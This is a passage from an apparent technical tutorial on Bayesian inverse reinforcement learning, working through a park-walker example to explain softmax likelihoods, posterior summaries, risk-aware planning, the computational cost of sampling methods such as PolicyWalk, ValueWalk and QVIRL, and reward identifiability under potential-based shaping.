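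| Grass weight | Short route | Long route | Lead of the long route | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.046 |
| −1 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.192 |
| −3 | −10 | −6 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.378 |
| −5 | −14 | −6 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.384 |

The walk is good evidence that she minds grass at least a little. The probability of a weight of 0 has fallen from 0.25 to 0.046, and the probability that she prefers the long route, which is the sum for −3 and −5, has risen from 0.5 to 0.76. A weight of −1 is still quite possible, since a walker with that weight would find the routes equally good and take the long one half the time.

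The walk gives almost no evidence about whether the weight is −3 or −5. Both candidates give the detour a probability close to 1, so another detour of the same kind would favour −5 over −3 by less than 2%. A walk with a longer detour could distinguish them. The learner also did not find out whether grass was the reason for her choice, because all four candidates were built on the assumption that it was.

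If she had crossed instead, the learner would have found out more. The likelihoods would have been 0.881, 0.5, 0.018 and 0.0003, which give posteriors of 0.63, 0.36, 0.013 and 0.0002.

### What slips do to the posterior

The eleven walks discussed earlier included ten detours and one crossing. Given these walks, a weight of −3 has a likelihood of 0.982¹⁰ × 0.018, or about 0.0150, compared with 0.0005 for −1 and 0.0003 for −5. Its posterior probability is 0.95, although the strict test eliminated it.

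Softmax choice makes a mistake less likely the more reward it loses. If the true weight is −5, the learner assigns it a probability of only 0.02 after the same eleven walks. A walker who minded grass that much would cross it by mistake about once in 3,000 walks, so the learner infers that she minds it less.

A simple remedy is to assume that people sometimes choose at random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a version from 2017 in which people follow the softmax formula in 90% of their choices and pick at random in the rest. A crossing then has a probability of at least 0.05 under every candidate. After the eleven walks, the posterior is 0.47 for −5 and 0.52 for −3.

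*Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) gives each observed action its own reliability. The algorithm infers these reliabilities along with the reward, which lets it discount isolated slips. It learned more accurately than earlier methods on simulated data and on real vehicle routes that contained noticeable noise.

### Beta and the scale of the reward

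When β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the reward. All the candidates then have the same likelihood, and the posterior is the same as the prior. As β grows towards infinity, the probability of the best action approaches 1 and the strict test returns, with equally good actions sharing the probability. The single detour gives these posteriors:

| β | Weight 0 | Weight −1 | Weight −3 | Weight −5 |
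|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.201 | 0.223 | 0.267 | 0.308 |
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.192 | 0.378 | 0.384 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The detour distinguishes the candidates −3 and −5 slightly better at β = 0.1 than at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the walker is so erratic that she would often cross the grass even if she disliked it, so neither candidate makes the detour almost certain.

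Because the softmax formula contains only the product βQ∗, the scale of the reward now acts like β. Penalties of 2 per step and 6 per grass cell express the same trade-off as penalties of 1 and 3, so the strict test gives both the same result. Under softmax choice with β = 1, a walker with the larger penalties is steadier and crosses the grass once in about 3,000 walks instead of once in 56.

Behaviour alone therefore cannot determine both β and the scale of the reward. According to the survey of human feedback, researchers need a reward of known size to calibrate β, and the usual formula sets β to 1. In the grass example, setting both β and the penalty for each step to 1 is an assumption about the walker's reliability, namely that she takes a route that is one step shorter 2.7 times as often as the alternative.

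### From the posterior to a decision

The posterior gives several possible estimates of how much the walker minds grass. The most probable weight is −5, but it is less than one percentage point more probable than the next. The median is −3 and the mean is −3.25. Ramachandran and Amir recommend the mean to minimise expected squared error and the median to minimise expected absolute error. They consider the most probable reward less representative when the posterior has several peaks, as it typically does in IRL.

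The choice of summary can also change what a robot does. Suppose a robot plans another walk for her, where a shortcut crosses one grass cell and the way round takes 4 extra steps. Counting only what differs between the routes, the shortcut has a reward equal to the grass weight and the way round has a reward of −4. A route's loss is the better route's reward minus its own.

| Grass weight | Posterior | Loss from crossing | Loss from going round |
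|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046 | 0 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.192 | 0 | 3 |
| −3 | 0.378 | 0 | 1 |
| −5 | 0.384 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected loss | | 0.38 | 1.14 |

A robot that acts on the most probable candidate takes her round. One that minimises the expected loss takes her across.

A cautious robot must also decide which bad outcomes to guard against. Bajgar and colleagues measure the average total reward in the worst 10% of cases under the posterior. Going round is better by that measure, because its reward is always −4 while crossing could have a reward of −5. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the value at risk of the loss, which is a figure that the loss stays within with a chosen probability. At 95%, the value at risk is 1 for crossing and 3 for going round, so a robot using this measure would cross, even with the same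 posterior.

To estimate the value at risk, Brown and Niekum sample rewards from the posterior, compute the policy's loss under each, sort the losses and take the one at the chosen quantile, with a margin for the limited number of samples. They first normalise the reward weights, because otherwise scaling them up could make the loss arbitrarily large. They advise against planning for the worst-case reward, which puts all its weight on the feature where the robot and the demonstrator differ most and may be extremely unlikely given the demonstrations.

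Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that plans with the most probable reward, finds the state where the resulting policy has the highest value at risk, and asks for a demonstration there. It stops asking once the risk is below a threshold in every state.

Cautious planning made only a modest difference when Bajgar and colleagues tested it on 100 random grid worlds, using samples from the true posterior. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the truly optimal one scores 100, planning for the worst 10% of cases raised the average in those cases from 59.9 to 62.1 but lowered the expected return under the posterior from 112.1 to 107.7. Under the true reward, the ordinary policy scored 75.4 and the cautious one 75.8.

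### Why the average reward is enough

A few lines are enough to prove Ramachandran and Amir's result that a learner minimises its expected loss by acting optimally for the average reward.

Let pᵢ be the posterior probability of candidate Rᵢ, and let R̄ = Σᵢ pᵢRᵢ be the mean reward. Let Vπ(s, R) be the value of policy π from state s under reward R, and let V∗(s, R) be the highest value any policy can achieve. The loss of π under Rᵢ is V∗(s, Rᵢ) − Vπ(s, Rᵢ).

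The proof starts from the earlier equation for the value of a policy, Vπ = (I − γPπ)⁻¹R, where Pπ holds the transition probabilities under π. The matrix does not depend on the reward, so the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards. Averaging the values over the candidates therefore gives the same answer as averaging the rewards first:

Σᵢ pᵢVπ(s, Rᵢ) = Vπ(s, R̄)

The expected loss becomes

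Σᵢ pᵢ[V∗(s, Rᵢ) − Vπ(s, Rᵢ)] = Σᵢ pᵢV∗(s, Rᵢ) − Vπ(s, R̄)

The first term on the right does not depend on π, so the expected loss is smallest when Vπ(s, R̄) is largest. By definition, the optimal policy for R̄ maximises this value from every state, so it also minimises the expected loss. In the example, the mean grass weight of −3.25 is better than −4, so the robot should cross.

One condition of the result is that every candidate must refer to the same environment, the one in which the robot will act, because the proof uses one set of transition probabilities. If that environment changes, the robot has to solve the mean reward again. Ramachandran and Amir left open how well an inferred reward works when the learner's transition probabilities differ from the expert's.

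The robot must also have no chance to learn more before it acts. If it could ask the walker about grass first, it would always choose the better route, and the expected loss would fall from 0.38 to zero. An answer would therefore be worth up to 0.38 of a step, but a robot following the optimal policy for the mean reward never asks.

The result also fails under risk aversion, because the proof averages good and bad cases. Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem for every p-norm used to combine the losses from different states into one number, but the proof works only when the losses are added up. Suppose two candidates are equally probable and the robot must choose an action in each of two places. In each place, the action that is better on average loses 1 under one candidate only, and the alternative loses 1.1 under the other only. If the two better actions lose under different candidates,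 a robot that takes both is certain to lose 1 in one of the places. If it switched to the alternative in one place, it would lose nothing under one candidate and at most 1.1 in any one place under the other, which cuts the expected largest loss from 1 to 0.55.

The candidates also need a common scale. If we multiply both penalties in the −5 candidate by ten, a step has a penalty of 10 and a grass cell has a penalty of 50. The candidate still predicts the original detour almost with certainty, so the posterior barely changes. But its larger penalties now dominate the mean, which penalises a grass cell 4.6 times as much as a step, so the robot takes her around the grass.

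### Habits, hard choices and learners

The softmax likelihood can be useful even when the agent does not follow it. Ramachandran and Amir tested it on simulated agents that had stopped learning slightly short of the optimal policy, and on others that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method was substantially better than Ng and Russell's at recovering the rewards and finding good policies. People deviate from the softmax in ways that are harder to handle than those of the simulated agents.

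#### Independent errors

The formula treats every walk as an independent decision, but people have habits. Suppose the walker does not mind grass, happened to go round it on her first day, and has done so out of habit ever since. After ten detours, the learner gives the true weight of 0 a probability of about three in ten billion. But her ten walks provide no more evidence than one, so the probability should still be 0.046.

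*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) proposes applying the softmax to whole policies. In this model, a person adopts a policy with a probability that rises exponentially with its expected return, and then keeps to it. In the paper's example, a commuter takes a slightly longer route to work four days running. Ordinary softmax choice with a known reward still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day, while the paper's model predicts the longer one again.

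They tested both models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, ordinary softmax choice predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The new model adapted to each player within a single game of under three minutes, and did nearly as well as a model trained on many recordings of human play. It is much harder to compute because it needs a distribution over all possible policies, which they approximated with neural networks. They assumed that the reward was known and left inferring rewards with the new model to later work. Brown and Niekum cite several studies in which ordinary softmax choice described human behaviour well, so it may still work in simpler tasks than Overcooked.

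#### One beta for every state

A single β implies that the walker is equally reliable wherever the same amount is at stake. She is probably less reliable in a park she has never visited or when she is in a hurry. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces β with a function β(s) that can vary between states. This adds an ambiguity, because her behaviour looks the same in a state where she cares little as in one where she chooses carelessly. Lerner notes that data from one person cannot separate the two, and proposes observing several people who share a goal but differ in skill. The paper is preliminary, with one small simulated example and no results from human data.

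Letting a demonstrator's skill vary by state does not always help. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) reports four experiments on learning from demonstrators of varying skill, and this flexibility helped only in the one where the task called for several different skills.

In real-time tasks, how far ahead people look may vary. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) combines policies that plan to different depths for the same reward, in a mixture that depends on the state. Compared with a standard method that plans over the full horizon, this raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 0.549 to 0.647 for 52 people crossing a simulated road, and from 0.629 to 0.718 for 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The learned reward was consistent with the standard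 method's, so the improvement came from a better model of how people plan. A designer who cares mainly about the reward may therefore be able to keep the simpler model. A learner can also treat β as unknown and infer it.

#### A stationary policy

The product of likelihoods does not depend on the order of events. Suppose the walker crosses the mud five times, decides that she hates it, and goes round on the next five walks. The learner would reach the same posterior if she had alternated between the routes, and that posterior gives a probability of 0.99 to the weight of −1, under which she has no preference between them.

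*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) finds evidence that assuming a fixed policy worsens inference when the person is still learning. In most cases, modelling the person as a learner gave good results even with the wrong settings for how she learns. A learner could also be more informative than an expert, because her progress helped distinguish rewards that a fixed policy could not.

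*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that how much an observer can infer depends on the kind of learner. The first kind it considers is a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero over time. An observer can find a nearly optimal policy by copying the learner's latest action in each state. But no method can guarantee to recover the sizes of the rewards, because a learner can settle on the better action without revealing how much better it is.

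They then considered a learner whose choice probabilities gradually approach those given by the softmax formula. The observer can recover the relative values of the actions by counting how often the learner takes each one. If she goes round 55 times for every time she crosses, and β = 1, the value of going round must be about 4 higher than that of crossing. Her occasional mistakes show how strong her preference is, as long as she makes them at the rate the formula assumes.

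## The cost of solving every candidate

To score a candidate, the learner needs the Q-values that an agent with that reward would act on, so it has to solve a forward problem for every candidate. A few lines of arithmetic were enough for a walker with two routes, but larger problems need an algorithm, which the learner may have to run thousands or millions of times.

### Counting the work of value iteration

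The standard algorithm is value iteration, the repeated use of the Bellman optimality equation to improve rough guesses. The guesses usually start at zero, and one pass through every action in every state is a sweep. These are the sweeps for the woman at the park gate, with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the café and −2 on the lawn:

| Sweep | Café | Lawn | Second stretch of pavement | First stretch of pavement | Gate: cross | Gate: go round |
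|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 0 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 8.1 | 6.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 8.1 | 6.3 | 7.29 |

Each sweep propagates the café's reward one move further back. The reward reaches the gate via the lawn in the third sweep and via the pavement in the fourth, so a program that stopped after three sweeps would send her across the lawn.

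In most problems the Q-values never become exact, but each sweep multiplies their error by γ or less, where the error is the largest gap between a current Q-value and its true value. This is because a new Q-value is the reward, which is exact, plus γ times an average of the best values in the next states, and taking a maximum or an average cannot widen the largest gap. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves the same bound for the economists' version of the Q-values, which includes the extra rewards the observer cannot see.

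Consider a 10 by 10 grid with four actions that always succeed, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.95. No Q-value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 in size, so a first guess of zero is wrong by at most 20. After n sweeps the error is at most 20 × 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 0.01 at n = 149. A sweep has 100 × 4 = 400 updates, so one candidate takes 59,600. The grids of weights from earlier, with five features, then need this much work:

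| Values per weight | Candidates | Updates | Time at 100 million updates a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,125 | 186 million | 2 seconds |
| 21 | 4,084,101 | about 240 billion | 41 minutes |
| 101 | about 10.5 billion | about 630 trillion | 10 weeks |

On a world this small, even four million candidates are affordable, and several processors can share the list because no candidate depends on another.

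Greater accuracy takes few extra sweeps. With β = 1, an error of 0.01 in the Q-values can change the probability of one observed choice by about 2%, so over 100 choices a candidate's likelihood could be wrong by a factor of up to 7.4. Cutting the error to 0.001 reduces that factor to 1.2 and takes only 45 more sweeps. Looking further ahead requires many more sweeps. With γ = 0.99, the first guess may be wrong by 100 and the error shrinks by only 1% a sweep, so getting it below 0.01 takes 917 sweeps.

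### Large and continuous state spaces

The number of states is a much bigger problem. Lunar Lander is a standard test in which a program lands a simulated spacecraft. The state consists of the craft's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, its angle, its rate of turn, and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. If a designer allows ten values for each of the six continuous quantities, there are 4 million states. With four engine commands, a single sweep takes 16 million updates, about as many as it takes to solve 268 candidates on the small grid. Allowing twenty values for each quantity would make every sweep 64 times as long.

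For continuous problems, researchers therefore usually train a policy by trial and error, often with a neural network, instead of using sweeps. Each candidate reward may then need its own training run. In *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) worked with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. Their training algorithm gave different results each time, so they trained three policies for every candidate and averaged the likelihoods.

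Methods that fit a single reward face the same computational burden. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) describes the classic design as a nested loop, which takes a lot of computation because every adjustment of the reward involves a full reinforcement learning run. Some recent methods improve the policy by only a few steps between reward adjustments. This reduces the computation, but it remains a burden, and the learning can become unstable.

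*Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives timings for CartPole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. One existing method, ML-IRL, took about 510 seconds per pass of its outer loop. Solving 3,125 candidates one after another at 510 seconds each would take about 18 days.

### Warm starts

Two candidates that differ slightly in one weight usually have similar solutions, so the learner can use the first solution as the starting point for the second. With value iteration, this saves only a modest share of the sweeps. Suppose the candidates differ by 0.1 in one weight and no feature exceeds 1. Their Q-values then differ by at most 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2, so the starting error is 2 instead of 20. Reducing the error to 0.01 then takes 104 sweeps instead of 149.

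Ramachandran and Amir save more by reusing the policy. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, is the random walk over a grid of rewards described earlier. At each step it holds a reward R and the optimal policy π for it, and does the following:

1. Pick a neighbouring reward R̃ at random.
2. Compute the Q-values of π under R̃.
3. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one π takes, repair the policy.
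4. Move to R̃ with a probability equal to the ratio of its posterior probability to that of R, or with certainty if the ratio is above 1.

The second step takes little computation because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. In the earlier equation V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, changing the reward of one state changes V by a multiple of one column of (I − γP)⁻¹. On the 10 by 10 grid, this takes a few hundred multiplications if the program has stored that matrix. The repair uses policy iteration, which switches to the best action in each state, computes the new policy's values and repeats until no switch helps. After a small change in the reward, a few rounds are usually enough.

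In the park example, suppose the algorithm is at the candidate with −2 on the lawn, whose policy is to go round. Moving to −1.5 raises the Q-value of crossing from 6.3 to 6.75. This is still below the 7.29 for going round, so the policy doesn't change. With β = 1 and a uniform prior, the new candidate makes one observed detour 0.87 times as probable as the old one did, so the algorithm accepts the move 87% of the time. If it later reaches −0.5, crossing is worth 7.65 and the policy has to change at the gate. The algorithm needs only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so it never has to sum over all the candidates.

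#### How many steps the walk needs

A random walk gives the right posterior only if it runs for long enough. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, for N states and a uniform prior, PolicyWalk comes within an error ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps. A list with just two reward values per state has 2ᴺ candidates, so for large N the walk would take far fewer steps than there are candidates.

The theorem requires the largest reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. The paper argues that this is no real restriction, because multiplying all the rewards by a constant afterwards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But under softmax choice, smaller rewards also make the agent less reliable at choosing the best action. With 1,000 states, rewards of at most 0.001 and γ = 0.9, no two Q-values differ by more than 0.02. If β = 1, the agent takes the best action at most 1.02 times as often as the worst,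 so its behaviour gives almost no evidence about its reward.

Raising β to compensate would break the guarantee, since the proof's bound grows exponentially with β times the size of the rewards. Even in the case the theorem covers, the constant hidden by the O can include a factor of e⁴⁰, or more than 10¹⁷, as it does when γ = 0.9, β = 1 and the largest reward is exactly 1/N. The proof shows how the number of steps grows with the number of states, but a designer can't use it to decide when to stop.

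The experiments are better evidence that the method works. It beat Ng and Russell's algorithm on simulated agents acting in random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states. On a 16-state problem, Ramachandran and Amir also compared samples from PolicyWalk with the generated rewards that had led the expert to the same trajectory, and the two distributions were very close. They did not report running times.

### Reusing solved policies

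With linear rewards, the learner can also reuse a policy for candidates that are nowhere near the one it was solved for. The reason is the formula for the value of a policy that set up the grid of weights. It follows in one line, because the weights are the same at every step and so come out of the expectation:

value of π = E[Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

To find μ(π), the learner evaluates the policy once per feature, using the feature as the reward. It can then calculate the policy's value under any candidate as the dot product of μ(π) and the candidate's weights. For 3,125 candidates with five features, these dot products take 15,625 multiplications, compared with 186 million updates to solve every candidate.

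The dot product gives the value of the old policy under the new reward, which may be less than the value of the best policy. If the learner has solved only the candidate that rewards only the café, its one stored policy crosses the lawn. Under the weights (−2, 0, 10), the dot product correctly values crossing at 6.3, but the best route is worth 7.29.

A learner can use stored policies to rule out candidate reward functions without solving them. If a stored policy has a higher value than the observed behaviour under a candidate's weights, the behaviour is not optimal for that candidate. If no stored policy does, the behaviour may still be suboptimal, because a policy not yet computed could have a higher value.

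#### Combining stored policies

A learner can often get a better policy by combining the ones it has. For each action, it computes the return from taking that action once and then following each stored policy, and it picks the action with the highest return. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored one. This is enough to find the detour in the park. The agent has no more choices after the first move, so the stored policy gives the correct value for going round as well.

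The combined policy can still be suboptimal. Suppose an ice-cream kiosk is two moves down a side path, and the only stored policy heads for the café from everywhere. For a candidate that rewards only the kiosk, the learner evaluates the side path by imagining one step down it and then following the stored policy, which turns back. This route never reaches the kiosk, so the learner gives the side path a value of zero.

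Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, deal with this by choosing which rewards to solve. They aim for a convex coverage set, a finite set of policies that includes an optimal one for every possible choice of weights. With this set, the learner can find the optimal policy for any new weights without further training. In the park, five values for each of three weights give 125 candidates, but either going round or crossing is optimal for each of them, so two solutions are enough.

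Larger problems may need many more policies, though Alegre and colleagues also bound the loss from using an incomplete set. Softmax scoring is more demanding than finding an optimal policy, because its denominator includes the Q-values of actions that the optimal policy never takes. For those Q-values to be correct, the stored policies must also be optimal in the states those actions lead to.

### Solving fewer candidates

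A learner that needs only one reward may not have to solve any candidate. Given the agent's whole policy, Ng and Russell's optimality condition is a set of linear inequalities in the reward, so the learner can search directly for a reward that satisfies them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) recovered a reward for a 16 by 16 grid this way in 1.65 seconds, where other methods generally take minutes. It used the optimal action in all 256 states, which is far more information than a few observed walks would reveal.

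#### Separating the expert from earlier policies

Abbeel and Ng need only the expert's feature expectations, μ(E), which they estimate by averaging over demonstrations. Their method solves one reward at a time and lets the policies found so far determine the next:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, under which the expert beats every stored policy by the widest margin.
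3. Stop if this margin is below a tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise solve the forward problem for those weights, store the new policy and return to step 2.

Suppose the expert is the woman who goes round the lawn, and the first stored policy crosses it. Their feature expectations for grass, pavement and café are (0, 1.71, 0.729) and (0.9, 0, 0.81) respectively. The weights that give the widest margin point along the difference, (−0.9, 1.71, −0.081), which is (−0.47, 0.88, −0.04) when scaled to length 1. An agent with these weights goes round the lawn, so the new policy matches the expert exactly and the loop stops after solving one reward.

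The recovered weights include a small penalty for the café only because the detour reaches it a move later. Abbeel and Ng prove that when the loop stops, at least one stored policy performs within ε of the expert under the true reward, but they do not prove that the loop finds that reward. The rewards the loop solves are a poor sample of plausible explanations because it selects each one to expose a difference between the expert and the policies already stored.

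The formula in Abbeel and Ng's proof gives an upper limit on how many rewards the loop solves. With γ = 0.95 and a tolerance of 1, the limit is about 15,000 for five features and 33,000 for ten. A grid with five values per weight has 3,125 candidates for five features but 9.8 million for ten. In practice the loop solves far fewer rewards than the limit. Abbeel and Ng tracked it for 30 iterations on a map with 64 features, far too many for a grid of weights.

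They also ran 30 iterations for each of five driving styles in a simulator, using a two-minute demonstration of each style by one of the researchers. The learned policies imitated all five. The weight on collisions was −0.08 for a driver who avoided other cars and 0.23 for one who tried to hit them. The researchers chose among the stored policies by looking at how each one drove. A program can instead choose among them at random, with probabilities that bring the average features closest to the expert's.

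#### Predicting the score of an unsolved candidate

Balakrishnan and colleagues search the whole space of candidates but solve only a few of them. They use Bayesian optimisation, a general method for minimising a function that takes a lot of computation to evaluate. Here the function is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations, so a low value means a good fit. The program solves some initial candidates and fits a Gaussian process to their scores. The Gaussian process predicts the score of every other candidate and how uncertain each prediction is. The program then solves the candidate with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far, updates the predictions and repeats.

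The usual Gaussian process assumes that candidates with similar parameters have similar scores. This fails for rewards, because adding the same constant to the reward at every step changes the parameters but not the behaviour. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore compare candidates by a different quantity. For each demonstrated path τ, they generate random paths τ′ with the same starting point and length, and compute

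ρ(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / (exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ′)))

R(τ) is the discounted reward along the path. A constant added at every step changes the total for every path by the same amount, so it cancels out. The program can calculate ρ from the candidate reward and the paths without solving a forward problem. It then treats candidates with similar values of ρ as similar.

On a small grid where an agent collected coins, the new method needed 16 iterations on average to match the expert's return, compared with 630 for Ramachandran and Amir's method. The older method succeeded in 80% of runs and the new one in 70%. On a map of the Swedish town of Börlange with 20,199 states, the new method averaged 2 iterations and the older one 98. That test used simulated drivers and had three unknown weights. All of these problems had two or three unknown parameters, and the researchers left higher-dimensional rewards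 to later work.

For a designer with a finite list of candidates, this method has an advantage over Abbeel and Ng's loop because it predicts a likelihood even for candidates it has not solved. Multiplying these likelihoods by the prior would give an approximate posterior over the whole list.

A longer search does not always lead to better behaviour. The reward for the robot arm had two parameters, a penalty and the distance from the target within which the penalty stopped. At iteration 11, the best candidate had a small distance, which correctly required the arm to get close to the target. By iteration 90, the best candidate fitted the demonstrations better but had a much larger distance, so the arm could stop well short of the target, and the success rate of the learned policies fell.

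### From Q-values back to rewards

All of these methods go from rewards to Q-values, which is the expensive direction. To go the other way, the learner only has to rearrange the Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′)

If the Q-values are known, the right-hand side has no unknowns. Computing every reward on the 10 by 10 grid then takes 400 updates, as many as a single sweep of value iteration, which needs 149 sweeps. Bajgar and colleagues point out that each reward function has exactly one set of optimal Q-values and each set of Q-values is optimal for exactly one reward function, so a learner can search over Q-values without missing any reward function that could explain the behavior.

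When rewards depend only on the state, as in the park, the learner can propose a value for each state instead. Suppose it proposes 10 for the café, 7 for the lawn, 8.1 and 9 for the two stretches of pavement, and 7.29 for the gate. The reward for the lawn must then be 7 − 0.9 × 10 = −2, and the same calculation gives 0 for the pavement and the gate. The learner has found the earlier candidate with −2 on the lawn without having to solve it.

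But a learner that searches this way has to give up the list of candidates. If it raises the value of the first stretch of pavement from 8.1 to 8.5 and leaves the other values unchanged, that stretch gets a reward of 0.4, the second stretch keeps 0, and the gate gets −0.36. No weights on grass, pavement and café produce these rewards. Almost every other change to the values also gives a reward function that is not on the list. The designer therefore has to express their knowledge as a continuous prior, which makes some reward functions less probable but rarely excludes any.

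#### ValueWalk

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this idea into a sampling algorithm called ValueWalk. Like PolicyWalk, it proposes random steps and accepts or rejects each one, but it moves through Q-values. For each proposal, it computes the softmax likelihood from the Q-values and the prior from the rewards they imply. Both calculations are smooth, so the algorithm can also use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior to make long moves to Q-values that are still probable.

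The paper timed ValueWalk against PolicyWalk and a version of PolicyWalk with the same long moves as ValueWalk. It measured seconds per effective sample, the time needed to get as much information as one independent draw would give, because successive samples from a random walk resemble each other.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
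| PolicyWalk with long moves | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, the long moves made PolicyWalk 13 times faster, and searching over Q-values, as ValueWalk does, was another 24 times faster. Drawing a thousand effective samples would take nearly three days with PolicyWalk without the long moves, and 13 minutes with ValueWalk. Statistical tests on the smallest grid found no significant difference between the two methods' posteriors, so there was no sign that ValueWalk's speed made it less accurate.

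In continuous problems, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a small neural network that outputs Q-values. On CartPole, Lunar Lander and a double-pendulum task, it came close to the expert's performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, a Bayesian method from 2021. But it took 2 to 19 hours, while AVRIL took one to five minutes. AVRIL is faster because it learns a single best estimate of the Q-values, which also made its posteriors over rewards much too narrow.

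#### Q-based Variational IRL

Bajgar and colleagues keep the uncertainty about Q-values but avoid the long random walk. Their method, Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), assumes that the posterior over Q-values is roughly Gaussian and uses a neural network to output its means, spreads and correlations. They train the network to make the demonstrations probable while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior.

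The Bellman equation contains a maximum, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not itself Gaussian, so QVIRL approximates it. It takes the actions two at a time and replaces each maximum with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. It uses another approximation for the softmax likelihood.

Bajgar and colleagues checked QVIRL on the 100 random 8 by 8 grids from their test of cautious planning, where ValueWalk supplied the samples from the true posterior. QVIRL's 90% intervals for a state's reward contained the true reward 90% of the time, as they should, while AVRIL's contained it 52% of the time. Under the true reward, policies based on QVIRL's average reward scored 70.8, close to the 75.4 from ValueWalk's samples. Policies based on AVRIL's average reward scored −22.2, worse than a random policy, which scored 0.

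QVIRL was also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. With 20 demonstrations of each game, it scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong method that learns a single estimate. Its uncertainty estimates were good enough to guide the choice of useful demonstrations. On the small grids, it learned almost as much from each request to the expert as ValueWalk did, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten requests.

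The Gaussian approximation is less reliable for rare, bad outcomes. Using QVIRL's posterior to plan for the worst 10% of cases raised the average return in those cases only from 49.0 to 49.7, and lowered the expected return from 106.4 to 89.6. ValueWalk's cautious policy scored 62.1 on the same worst-case measure.

QVIRL also requires the designer to choose β in advance and, in continuous tasks, to set how much the prior counts against the demonstrations. On small grids, Bayes' rule fixes that balance. In tests with the wrong β, slightly underestimating the agent's reliability did less harm than overestimating it, and with few demonstrations it even gave the best results.

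## Candidates that predict the same behaviour

Several candidates may fit the behaviour equally well. In the grass example, one detour left the weights −3 and −5 almost equally probable, at 0.378 and 0.384. These two make slightly different predictions, so more walks of the same kind would eventually distinguish them. If the true weight is −5, it would take about 180 more walks for −5 to become twenty times as probable as −3. Other candidates make exactly the same predictions as each other, so more walks in the same park can't distinguish them.

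### Where two rewards can agree

#### In every environment

Like rescaling, adding the same constant c to every state's reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged in a process that never ends, because it raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ).

Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a setting where a person brings the same private reward to every task, and each task adds a known reward of its own. They proved that two private rewards lead to the same optimal policies in all such tasks only if they differ by a constant. Scale matters here because the private reward is added to a reward of known size. If a task offers 4 points for stepping on the grass, a person with a grass weight of −3 will step on it and one with −5 won't. Amin and colleagues treat the remaining constant as a matter of notation, since no task could reveal it.

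Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change behaviour if the agent can choose when the process ends. In the grass example, adding 1 would cancel the penalty of −1 for each step. A walker with a grass weight of −1 would then always go round the grass, though the two routes were equally good before.

#### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described a larger family of equivalent rewards in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. Shaping changes the reward for a move from s to s′ as follows:

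R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms cancel along a path. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀) as long as states where the process ends have a potential of zero. The total therefore changes by the same amount for every path from a given start, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

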